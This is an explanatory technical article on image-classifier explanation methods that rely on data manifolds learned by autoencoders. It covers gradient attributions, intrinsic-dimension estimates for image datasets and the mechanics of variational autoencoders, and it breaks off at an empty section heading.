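# Explaining image classifiers with data manifolds learned by generative autoencoders

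## Images, manifolds, autoencoders and attributions

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "healthy" for a chest X-ray. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its scores agree with the labels on a large set of example images. The trained network may be very accurate, but a doctor can learn little from its millions of weights about why it classified a particular X-ray as pneumonia. Explanation methods try to explain such a result, usually by marking the pixels that mattered or by showing how the image would have to differ for the answer to change.

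Most of these methods vary the image and track how the classifier's scores change, but many of the variations produce images that no camera would. One family of methods therefore trains a second network, a generative autoencoder, to model what realistic images look like, and considers only variations that keep the image realistic. Supporters of this approach argue that its explanations are more faithful to the classifier and easier to read. Their geometric argument starts by treating an image as a point in space.

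### Images as points

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 brightness values. If each value has its own axis, the image is a single point in a space of D = 1,024 dimensions. The images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so they are points in 784 dimensions. Colour images have three values per pixel, so a 32 by 32 colour image has D = 3,072.

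Almost every point in such a space is noise. With 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^2466 possible images of 32 by 32 pixels. *Recomposed realities* (2025) gives the number of possible one-megapixel grey images as 2^8,000,000, which has about 2.4 million digits, and only a tiny fraction of those images would resemble photographs. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes a thought experiment in which someone sets every pixel at random and repeats this until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice, this would never happen. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other because features such as a patch of sky or the edge of a table extend across many pixels. Independent random values break those dependencies, so the result looks like television static.

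A natural image still looks natural if we shift, rotate, enlarge or brighten it slightly. Such changes trace paths through pixel space, and *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) cites these paths as the reason for thinking that photographs lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image (it looks like a double exposure). A straight line between two photographs therefore leaves the set of photographs, so the surfaces must be curved.

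### Manifolds and their directions

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn, 2024) uses the example of a "swiss roll", a sheet curled into a spiral in ordinary space. Two numbers, t and s, fix a point on the sheet, and its coordinates in space are (t cos t, s, t sin t). The intrinsic dimension of a manifold, d, is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving it. The roll has d = 2, and the space around it has dimension D = 3.

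Those directions are the tangent directions. On the roll, one runs along the axis and the other runs around the spiral. A small step in either direction, or in any mixture of the two, keeps the point on the sheet to first order, with an error that shrinks as the square of the step. A normal direction is at right angles to every tangent direction and leads straight off the sheet. At t = 2π, for instance, the tangent directions are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2π), and the normal direction is (2π, 0, −1). Any small change splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and a normal part. The projector P is the matrix that keeps the tangent part and discards the normal part.

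Two points on a curved sheet can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. For example, the points of the roll at t = 2π and t = 4π, with the same s, lie on neighbouring layers. The straight line between them is about 6.3 units long and crosses the empty gap between the layers, while the route along the sheet is about 60 units long. An explanation method that moves in a straight line through pixel space may cross similar gaps.

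The manifold hypothesis says that natural images lie near a manifold whose dimension d is far smaller than D. Without a smoothness condition the hypothesis is trivial, because, as Freeborn notes, a single curve (d = 1) could pass through every point of any dataset. Freeborn therefore offers a version that caps the manifold's volume and limits how tightly it may bend. Published estimates of d for common image collections are far below D. The value of d is known exactly for a set of digit images that Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, with D = 1,024 and d = 10. Each of these images has ten independent tangent directions and 1,014 normal ones. The tangent part of a random direction is only about √(10/1,024), or a tenth, of its full length, so adding noise to an image moves it almost straight off the manifold.

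### Autoencoders and generative models

Nobody can write down an equation for the manifold of photographs, so researchers approximate it from examples. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a latent code, a list of k numbers with k much smaller than D, and the decoder g turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over the training images. Since only k numbers pass from the encoder to the decoder, the networks can reconstruct images well only by exploiting regularities that the images share.

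A generative model produces new images that resemble its training images, typically by drawing random numbers and transforming them. A plain autoencoder is not a generative model because its encoder may leave regions of the latent space unused. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that a code from one of these regions can decode to a point away from the data manifold, the unknown set near which real images lie. The variational autoencoder (VAE) trains the encoder and decoder together so that random codes also decode to realistic images. The set of all images that the decoder can produce is the learned manifold, which the methods use as a stand-in for the data manifold.

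### Gradients, attributions and counterfactuals

Let f(x) be the score that the classifier gives image x for the class it predicts. The gradient of f at x is a list of D numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the score changes when that value rises and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates the use of the gradient by first considering a simple classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of the pixels, but close to any one image it can be approximated by a weighted sum plus a constant, and the gradient gives the weights.

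An attribution gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the prediction. Four of them recur throughout the literature on manifolds:

- The gradient attribution is the gradient itself, ∇f(x).
- Input × Gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of its pixel, x ⊙ ∇f(x).
- SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in the paper of that name, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.
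- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image x̄, often all black, to x, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images: (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

The last of these addresses a defect of the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient attribution for x is also zero, even though only x could have raised the output. Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 gives x an attribution of 1. In general, its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. Multiplying by pixel values has a drawback, which Smilkov and colleagues point out: if black has the value 0,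 Input × Gradient can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the ball matters.

Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look like speckle, with high scores on pixels scattered seemingly at random. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle shows how the network decides. They suspected that it arises because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image, so they averaged them.

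A counterfactual explanation shows a changed version of the input that receives a different prediction, ideally with the smallest possible change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank customer who is told that the bank refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have granted it on £45,000. For images, the smallest change that alters a network's prediction is often a pattern too faint to see, so a viewer learns nothing from comparing the two pictures.

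### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They warn that human judges can measure only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

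Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that an explanation can look good without reflecting what the classifier learned. They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the explanations after each step. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values as they pass back through the network, kept producing the same crisp outlines of the object. Since randomizing the weights destroys whatever the network has learned, those outlines can't depend on it. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. The plain gradient looked much uglier, but it changed with the weights and so passed the test.

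Passing such a test is a minimal requirement. Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness because they cannot observe a network's decision process, so they rely on proxies with differing assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

The distinction matters for explanations built on a learned manifold because a decoder trained on real images makes almost anything that passes through it look plausible. Bordt and colleagues raise this problem with their own proposal, pointing out that a random tangent direction of an image looks structured but has no connection with the classifier. They therefore treat closeness to the tangent directions as necessary for a good attribution, but not sufficient.

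### The argument for staying on the manifold

The claim that such explanations are also more faithful rests on a four-step argument. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) published the closest version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They wanted explanations that a dishonest developer could not easily manipulate.

1. Natural images lie near a manifold of dimension far below D.
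2. Training fixes the classifier's behaviour only on and near that manifold, because that is where all the training images are.
3. An explanation of what the classifier learned should depend only on what training fixed.
4. The learned manifold is close enough to the real one to take its place.

If all four hold, the normal part of a gradient is an accidental result of training, and the explanation shown to a user should be the tangent part, P∇f(x), with P computed from the decoder. Anders and colleagues add that this would explain the speckle in gradient maps, because there are far more normal directions than tangent ones and the gradient's values along them are more or less arbitrary.

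For example, suppose images have only two pixels, and these are equal in every real image. The data then lie on a diagonal line with tangent direction (1, 1). Three classifiers that compute the scores x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ agree on every real image, so no amount of training data could distinguish them. Yet their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2), which assign different importance to the two pixels. Projecting any of these gradients onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5).

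Whether the projection has removed an accident or a fact about the classifier depends on what the explanation is for. The third classifier does subtract the second pixel, and an image with unequal pixels, from a faulty sensor or an attacker, would reveal this. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for two networks only if their outputs are equal on all inputs. The third step of the argument relies on a much stronger requirement, that explanations be identical whenever two networks agree on realistic inputs. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the classifier learned from its training data, but someone who wants to know how it will behave on any input has less reason to accept it.

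The fourth step carries a different risk because it can fail without any visible sign. If the decoder has not learned some way in which real images vary, such as the faint texture that separates a diseased lung from a healthy one, then P treats that texture as a direction normal to the manifold and removes it. The remaining explanation will look clean and realistic but leave out the texture the classifier used.

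## How low-dimensional are natural images?

The manifold hypothesis combines three claims: natural images vary in far fewer than D independent ways, the set they form is a smooth manifold, and real images lie near that set rather than exactly on it. Any of these could be false while the others are true, and explanation methods depend on them to different degrees. Low dimension alone justifies ruling out most pixel changes as unrealistic. The projector P also requires smoothness, because the tangent directions must be well defined at every image.

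Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, quote Cayton's 2005 version of the manifold hypothesis, in which data points are "actually samples from a low-dimensional manifold" and so lie exactly on it. They illustrate the idea with photographs of a car, taken every five degrees around a full circle. Each photograph has 384 by 288 pixels, so pixel space has D = 110,592 dimensions, but only the camera angle changes, so the images lie along a closed curve of dimension d = 1. The curve bends through so many dimensions of pixel space that even the best-fitting 20-dimensional flat subspace captures only 91.5% of the variance. Counting the dimensions of a flat space that holds the data would therefore greatly overstate d.

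Whiteley and colleagues also give a statistical reason to expect such structure. They suppose that each image has a hidden position, such as the camera angle, and that each pixel value is a random function of this position plus noise. They prove that the images' coordinates along the directions of greatest variance gather around the set traced out by a continuous function of the hidden position as the number of images grows, provided the number of pixels grows faster. They assume that the functions for different pixels are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

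Photographs can't lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, because a camera adds noise to every pixel. Suppose the noise changes each pixel of a 28 by 28 image by about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole image then moves a distance of about 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, almost all of it off the manifold. At distances smaller than this, the images spread out in all D dimensions, so a dimension d far below D can describe them only at larger distances.

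### A formal test

Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned the hypothesis into a statement that an algorithm can check. They scale the data to fit inside a ball of radius 1 and ask whether a smooth manifold exists that meets four conditions:

- Its dimension is d.
- Its d-dimensional volume is at most V.
- Its reach is at least τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold.
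- The mean squared distance from a random data point to the manifold is at most ε.

The reach limits both how sharply the manifold bends and how close it comes to itself. On the swiss roll, a point halfway between neighbouring layers has a nearest point on each, so the reach is at most half the gap, or about 3.1.

The limit on volume matters even for a manifold that bends gently. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) constructs a curve (d = 1) without sharp bends that winds past exponentially many corners of a D-dimensional cube. The paper proves that a broad class of algorithms, including most training methods used in practice, needs exponentially many queries to learn certain small neural networks from data on this curve. In its experiments, a network learned its target from 1,000 examples when the data lay on a ten-dimensional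 sphere, regardless of D. When the data lay on the curve, training failed once D was large, even with fresh examples at every step.

The algorithm of Fefferman and colleagues takes a random sample of the data and returns one of two answers, which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ:

- A manifold exists with volume at most CV, reach at least τ/C and mean squared distance at most Cε.
- No manifold exists with volume at most V/C, reach at least Cτ and mean squared distance at most ε/C.

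Here C is a constant that depends only on d. Both answers can be true at once, in which case the algorithm may return either. The number of data points it needs is of the order of

n = (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where N = V (1/τ^d + 1/(ετ)^(d/2)).

This formula does not depend on the number of pixels, but n grows exponentially with d. For d = 10, V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, N is about 10^15 and n is about 2 × 10^25, far more images than anyone could collect. The number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with the product of n and V/τ^d. These are worst-case guarantees. Photographs may be an easier case, but the theorem provides no way to check. Nobody knows the right values of V, τ and ε for photographs, and a negative answer for one choice does not rule out any looser choice.

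Researchers have identified a specific manifold only in much smaller problems. Fefferman and colleagues cite a study of 3-by-3-pixel image patches (D = 9), which lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface called a Klein bottle. For whole photographs, most of the evidence consists of estimates of d.

### Estimating the dimension from neighbours

A common way to estimate d is to measure the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours in the dataset. Doubling the radius of a neighbourhood multiplies the number of data points inside it by 2 on a line, by 4 on a surface, and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. So in a high-dimensional set, most points in a neighbourhood lie close to its outer edge, and an image's nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it.

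To turn this into a formula, let T_j be the distance from an image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and let m be the number of neighbours used. If the points are evenly spread around x, each of the m − 1 closer neighbours lies within a distance r with probability (r/T_m)^d. The logarithm of T_m divided by such a neighbour's distance then has an average of 1/d, so the estimate is

d̂(x) = [ (1/(m − 1)) Σ ln(T_m/T_j) ]⁻¹, with the sum running from j = 1 to m − 1.

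Suppose the four nearest neighbours of one image are at distances 6, 7, 8 and 9. The three logarithms are ln(9/6) = 0.405, ln(9/7) = 0.251 and ln(9/8) = 0.118. Their average is 0.258, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.258, or 3.9. For a second image with neighbours at 8, 8.5, 8.8 and 9, the average is 0.066 and the estimate is 15.2. The usual correction for combining estimates averages the logarithms across both images before inverting, which gives 6.2. Averaging the two estimates directly would give 9.5.

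In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied this estimator to standard image collections and got the following results for different numbers of neighbours.

| Dataset | D | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
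| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

All of these values are tiny fractions of D. The estimate for MNIST nearly doubles between m = 3 and m = 20, but the order of the datasets hardly changes.

Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images whose dimension they could control. They used BigGAN, which generates images from 128 latent numbers. They fixed 118 of the numbers at zero and varied the other ten, so the resulting pictures of basenji dogs had a dimension of at most 10. As they generated more pictures, the estimate settled near 10.

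This check supports estimates of around 10, but larger estimates are less reliable. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025) placed 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, and a version of the same estimator gave 13.5. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers by varying all 120 latent numbers of another BigGAN. The estimated dimension was 22. Either most of the latent numbers barely affect the pictures, or the estimator misses most of the directions in which the pictures vary.

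The estimator assumes that the neighbourhood around each image is flat and evenly filled, which is unlikely to hold for ImageNet photographs if d is really 40. Filling a 40-dimensional set so densely that every image has a neighbour within a tenth of the set's width would take something like 10^40 images, so even a photograph's nearest neighbours would be far away. The table's values for photographs are therefore better read as rough lower estimates.

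Pope and colleagues also found signs that the dimension affects learning. They trained classifiers to tell apart generated images of basenjis and beagles, letting 16, 32, 64 or 128 latent numbers vary. The classifiers needed more examples to reach a given error when more latent numbers varied. Enlarging the images made little difference, but enlargement only repeats pixels, so it adds nothing new to learn.

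### Counting normal directions with a diffusion model

Another approach counts the normal directions and subtracts their number from D. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images by removing noise. At a noisy image z, the model gives a score, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. The score points from z towards the images that z probably came from.

If noise pushes an image off the manifold, the model can tell that something is wrong and point back. If noise pushes the image along the manifold, the result is another realistic image, and the model has almost nothing to correct. With a little noise, the score is therefore almost entirely normal to the manifold. The method uses this in four steps:

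1. Generate many points close to one image.
2. Compute the score at each of them.
3. Count the independent directions that these score vectors span, ignoring directions in which they are very weak.
4. Subtract this count from D.

On the swiss roll, the scores around the point at t = 2π would all lie close to the line through the origin and (2π, 0, −1). They would span one direction, so the method would return 3 − 1 = 2, the correct dimension.

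Kiani and colleagues, following earlier work, applied the method to three collections of 28 by 28 images. The estimated dimension ranged from 66 (the digit 1) to 120 (the digit 2) for the ten MNIST digits, from 128 to 205 for Japanese characters, and from 125 to 596 for items of clothing. The MNIST values are about ten times those in the table above. A class with d = 596 has only 188 normal directions out of 784, so it is hard to describe it as lying near a manifold of dimension "far smaller than D".

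Neighbour distances tend to miss directions when d is large and images are scarce, whereas the score method can count too many. The score method can use any number of generated points, but it counts a direction as tangent whenever the model's score along it is weak, including any direction in which the model has learned the data badly. It also works at a finer scale, so it can count small variations in the grey edges of a pen stroke as separate directions.

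### How far the estimators disagree

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on two datasets. The first had 698 images of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Researchers expect it to have d = 3, because only two camera angles and the lighting vary. The second had 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1, for which earlier estimates of d lie between 8 and 11. The table shows the seven estimators that they ran successfully on both.

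| Estimator | What it measures | Faces | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Ratio of the distances to the two nearest neighbours | 3.49 | 12.98 |
| Wasserstein | How fast random samples come to resemble each other as they grow | 4.13 | 9.49 |
| MLE | Neighbour distances, as in the formula above | 4.34 | 8.97 |
| TLE | Distances among the neighbours as well | 4.70 | 7.92 |
| MADA | Growth in the number of neighbours with radius | 5.86 | 8.67 |
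| Local PCA | Number of directions with substantial variance nearby | 10.05 | 15.41 |
| CA-PCA | The same kind of count, corrected for curvature | 25.71 | 84.66 |

The eighth, DanCo, returned values close to D, so the survey quotes figures of 4.00 and 9.98 from earlier studies that had adapted it.

The estimators that gave outlying values are not obviously bad. On 2,000 noiseless points from artificial manifolds, CA-PCA was almost exactly right. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that it fails on images because thousands of pixels contribute small, nonzero variances that add up. They still recommend CA-PCA and TwoNN as defaults, but warn that CA-PCA may overestimate the dimension of this kind of data. On the face images, these two estimators gave the highest and lowest values in the table.

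Noise makes the disagreement hard to resolve. In the survey's experiments, it pushed the estimates up, and larger samples did not correct this. Noise dominates in small neighbourhoods, while large ones include the manifold's curvature, which also distorts the estimate. Some researchers therefore estimate an "effective dimension" at a chosen scale instead of seeking a single true value. On that view, 8 and 85 could both be reasonable estimates for the digit 1, since 8 reflects slant, length and thickness, while 85 includes much fainter changes.

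The value of d matters because anyone training a decoder has to choose the latent dimension k beforehand. With k = 10, a decoder for the digit 1 could cover every tangent direction if d is about 8. If d is about 85, the decoder would miss about 75 directions, and P would remove the gradient's components along them.

### One manifold or several

All of these figures rest on the assumption that one value of d holds for the whole dataset, or at least for a whole class. Brown and colleagues doubted this, since writing an 8 plausibly involves more choices than writing a 1. They proposed that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. The different dimensions distinguish this from a single manifold, because in mathematics separate pieces of the same dimension still count as one manifold.

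Brown and colleagues first tested whether real images form several separate pieces. A decoder is a continuous function of its latent code, so its output forms one connected set. If the real images form several pieces, the decoder must also produce images in the gaps. They trained one Wasserstein autoencoder, a relative of the VAE, on each whole dataset and compared it with a set of such autoencoders, each trained on one class, using the same total computation. They scored the generated images by FID, which measures their statistical distance from real images, so lower is better. Training by class reduced FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the datasets at random instead raised it to 23.7 and 154.7, so the extra weights in the separate networks do not explain the gain.

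The gain could still have a different cause, because a network that generates only 8s has an easier task than one that generates all ten digits, even if the digits are connected. Separate training also worsened FID on CIFAR-100 from 145.0 to 209.9, which the authors attribute to the small number of images in each class. The evidence that classes are disconnected is therefore suggestive, and the authors acknowledge that some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected.

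Their evidence for different dimensions is more direct. They applied the neighbour formula to each class separately and found a wide range of estimates within every dataset except SVHN. When they repeated this on random subsets of each class, the estimates varied much less between subsets than between classes, so chance does not explain the range. This check would not detect a systematic bias that differed between classes. However, Kiani and colleagues also found large differences between classes with the score method, whose errors have other causes.

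Classifiers also tended to be less accurate on classes with a higher estimated dimension, but the correlation was weak. On CIFAR-100, it was between −0.24 and −0.27 for three classifiers. Weighting higher-dimensional classes more heavily in training raised one classifier's accuracy only from 61.38% to 61.77%.

### Whether "manifold" is the right word

A union of manifolds still allows only one dimension within each connected piece. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, go further and argue that the manifold hypothesis has the wrong name. They accept that natural images have low-dimensional structure, but point out that being low-dimensional is unrelated to being a manifold. The letter Y is one-dimensional but is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of its junction looks like a single line. Conversely, a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a space of a million dimensions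 is a manifold but is not low-dimensional.

Jones and Lanners hold that most real data have branches and changes of dimension. Both are easy to imagine in photographs. A picture of an empty sky has no bird in it, so the angle of a bird's wings cannot affect the pixels. As a bird flies in from the edge of the frame, its wing angle, size and colour all begin to affect them, so the number of independent directions rises along an unbroken sequence of realistic images. Jones and Lanners' argument is conceptual. For photographs, the measurements that best support it are the differences in dimension between classes, which do not show whether the dimension also changes within a class.

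If they are right, restricting an explanation to realistic changes still makes sense, but the projector P no longer has a clear meaning at some images. At the junction of the Y, the data run in three directions, so there is no single tangent line to project onto. Jones and Lanners offer a substitute that needs neither a manifold nor a fixed d. They weight the data points around x, giving nearer points more weight, and measure how a function and each coordinate vary together across them. These covariances give a gradient of the function along the data, even at a branching point. But the method needs data points close to x, which are scarce for photographs.

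### Evidence from image generators

Recent work on image generation also supports low dimension, without estimating d. Many generators learn from noisy images of the form z = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is a real image, ε is random noise and t sets the amount of noise. The network can learn to predict the clean image x, the noise ε, or a "velocity" such as ε − x. These choices are mathematically equivalent, because z, t and any one of the three determine the other two, but they require the network to represent different things. Noise varies in all D dimensions, and so does any velocity that includes it, while clean images should vary in far fewer if the hypothesis is correct.

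*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares predicting clean data with predicting velocity on two-dimensional data placed in spaces of 2, 8, 16 and 512 dimensions. A small network gave reasonable results in all four spaces when it predicted clean data, but failed in high dimensions when it predicted velocity. It had 256 hidden units per layer, so it could not represent all 512 coordinates of the noise in the largest space. On ImageNet, the paper's generator produced good images directly in pixel space when it predicted clean images, but performed catastrophically when it predicted velocity.

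*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result by Li and He, who found that a standard Transformer can generate images from raw pixels if it predicts clean images and passes each small patch through a narrow layer. Roheda and colleagues replaced the Transformer's main components with layers that compute polynomials, and found in a controlled test that their network also had to predict clean data.

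These results are strong evidence that clean images are less complex than noise, but much weaker evidence that they lie on a smooth manifold. Clean images would also be easier for a network of limited size to predict if they lay on a union of manifolds, on a branching set, or merely close to a flat subspace with most of their variance in a few directions. The narrow layer in Li and He's network also acts on patches, which may have a simple structure even when whole photographs do not. Roheda and colleagues describe low dimension as an "empirical and conjectural premise". When the noise is strong, the best prediction of the clean image is an average over many possible images, which is blurred and generally lies off the manifold. A generator can work well with such predictions because, unlike the projector P, it never has to identify the tangent directions at a particular image.

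## How a variational autoencoder learns a manifold and its tangent directions

To project a gradient at a particular image, P needs that image's tangent directions. A decoder can supply them because it is a function from codes to images, and anyone who has the network can differentiate it. The calculation takes only a few lines for a toy decoder that turns k = 2 latent numbers into an "image" of D = 3 pixels:

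g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁²).

The third pixel always equals the square of the first, so the images form a sheet in three-dimensional space, curved into a trough with a parabolic cross-section. The code z = (1, 0) produces the image (1, 0, 1). A real decoder uses many thousands of weights or more instead of this formula, and training finds them from examples.

### Encoding, sampling and decoding

A plain encoder assigns a single code to each image. The VAE, which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), assigns a small cloud of codes instead. It processes an image x in four steps:

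1. The encoder computes two lists of k numbers from x, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. A random number generator draws k independent numbers ε from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. These combine into the code z = μ + σ ⊙ ε.
4. The decoder turns the code into an image g(z).

Suppose the encoder receives the toy image (1, 0, 1) and returns μ = (1, 0) and σ = (0.1, 0.2). If the random draw is ε = (0.5, −1), the code is (1.05, −0.2) and the decoder returns (1.05, −0.2, 1.1025). The squared distance between this image and the original is 0.053.

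Step 3 keeps the randomness outside the networks. Once ε has a value, z is an ordinary differentiable function of μ and σ, so backpropagation can carry derivatives from the decoded image back to the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one draw of ε per image was enough if each training step used about 100 images.

### The training objective

Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average over the training images of

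The variational autoencoder's loss for an image x is L(x) = E‖x − g(z)‖² / (2γ) + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²), where the sum runs from j = 1 to k.

Here E is the average over the random draws, and γ is the variance of the noise that the model assumes in each pixel. The squared error suits continuous pixel values. For black-and-white images, Kingma and Welling instead used the log probability that the decoder gives to each pixel's actual colour.

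The first part of L is the reconstruction term, which penalizes decoded images that differ from the original. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the image's cloud of codes differs from the standard normal distribution. It is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. All images would then share the same cloud, and the code would carry no information about x. In the toy example with γ = 0.05, the draw above contributes 0.53 to the reconstruction term, and the KL term is 3.44.

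The reconstruction term alone would shrink σ to zero, because any noise in the code makes the reconstruction less accurate, while the KL term pushes σ towards 1. The best σ for each latent number depends on how strongly that number affects the image. Near z = (1, 0), raising z₁ by 0.1 raises the first pixel by 0.1 and the third by about 0.2, while raising z₂ by 0.1 changes only the second pixel, by 0.1. The expected squared error is therefore about 5σ₁² + σ₂². With the decoder held fixed, L is smallest when σ₁² = γ/(γ + 5) and σ₂² = γ/(γ + 1), which gives σ₁ = 0.10 and σ₂ = 0.22. A latent number with no effect on the image would get σ = 1, because only the KL term would depend on its σ.

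Kingma and Welling derived L from probability theory. Ideally, training would maximize the probability that the model assigns to the real images, but that probability is an average over all possible codes, which can't feasibly be computed for a neural decoder. Up to a constant, −L(x) is a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability of an image x, so minimizing L raises the bound.

The KL term also makes the VAE a generative model. It draws the clouds together around the origin, where random codes from the standard normal distribution also fall, so a random code probably lands near codes that the decoder was trained on. With k = 2, Kingma and Welling decoded a regular grid of codes to display the learned manifolds of digits and faces as arrays of small images.

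*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins et al., 2018) explains why neighbouring images on such a sheet resemble each other. When the clouds of codes for two images overlap, a code from the overlap could have come from either image, and the decoder can't reproduce both from it. The resulting reconstruction error is smaller when the images are similar. Training therefore tends to give similar images neighbouring codes, so that a small step in latent space makes a small change to the image.

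### Three related autoencoders

A plain autoencoder has neither the random draw nor the KL term, so nothing encourages similar images to have neighbouring codes or sets the scale of the latent numbers. For example, the encoder could multiply a latent number by 1,000 and the decoder could divide it by 1,000 without changing any reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction does not identify the data manifold either, because, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out, an autoencoder may also perfectly reconstruct images that lie off the manifold.

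A β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a constant β, usually greater than 1. In the toy example, this has the same effect on σ as multiplying γ by β, so β = 4 roughly doubles the noise, to σ₁ = 0.20 and σ₂ = 0.41. Wider clouds overlap more, which strengthens the pressure to place similar images together but lets less information through. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves that the best achievable value of the objective cannot improve as β rises, and links this to worse reconstructions.

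Burgess and colleagues compared the two models on pictures of a blurred spot in different positions on a black background, for which d = 2. The standard VAE encoded the position in four latent numbers. A small step in latent space usually moved the spot slightly, but at some points it made the spot jump, and codes near these points could decode to pictures with two spots. At these points, the derivative of the decoder does not describe a realistic movement. A β-VAE with β = 150 encoded the position in two latent numbers, and small steps along them made only small changes to the picture.

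In a second experiment, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true position, size, shape and angle of a white figure, and gradually raised the amount of information that could reach the decoder from 0.5 to 25 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Below 5 nats, the reconstructions captured only position. Size followed at around 6 nats, then shape, and finally angle at 23.8 nats. The order reflects how much encoding each property reduces the pixel error. A high β limits the same flow of information, so P could remove rotation from an explanation.

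*Adversarial Autoencoders* (Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2015) replaces the KL term with a third network, called a discriminator. Each training step first updates the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. It then trains the discriminator to distinguish the encoder's codes from random draws from a chosen distribution, and updates the encoder so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. This matches the codes of the whole dataset to that distribution, whereas the KL term acts on each image's cloud separately. With k = 2 on MNIST, Makhzani and colleagues found that the codes filled the latent space without holes, while a VAE with the same architecture left several small regions empty. They judged this by eye from two-dimensional plots, so it is weak evidence about the larger codes that photographs need.

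### How many latent numbers the decoder needs

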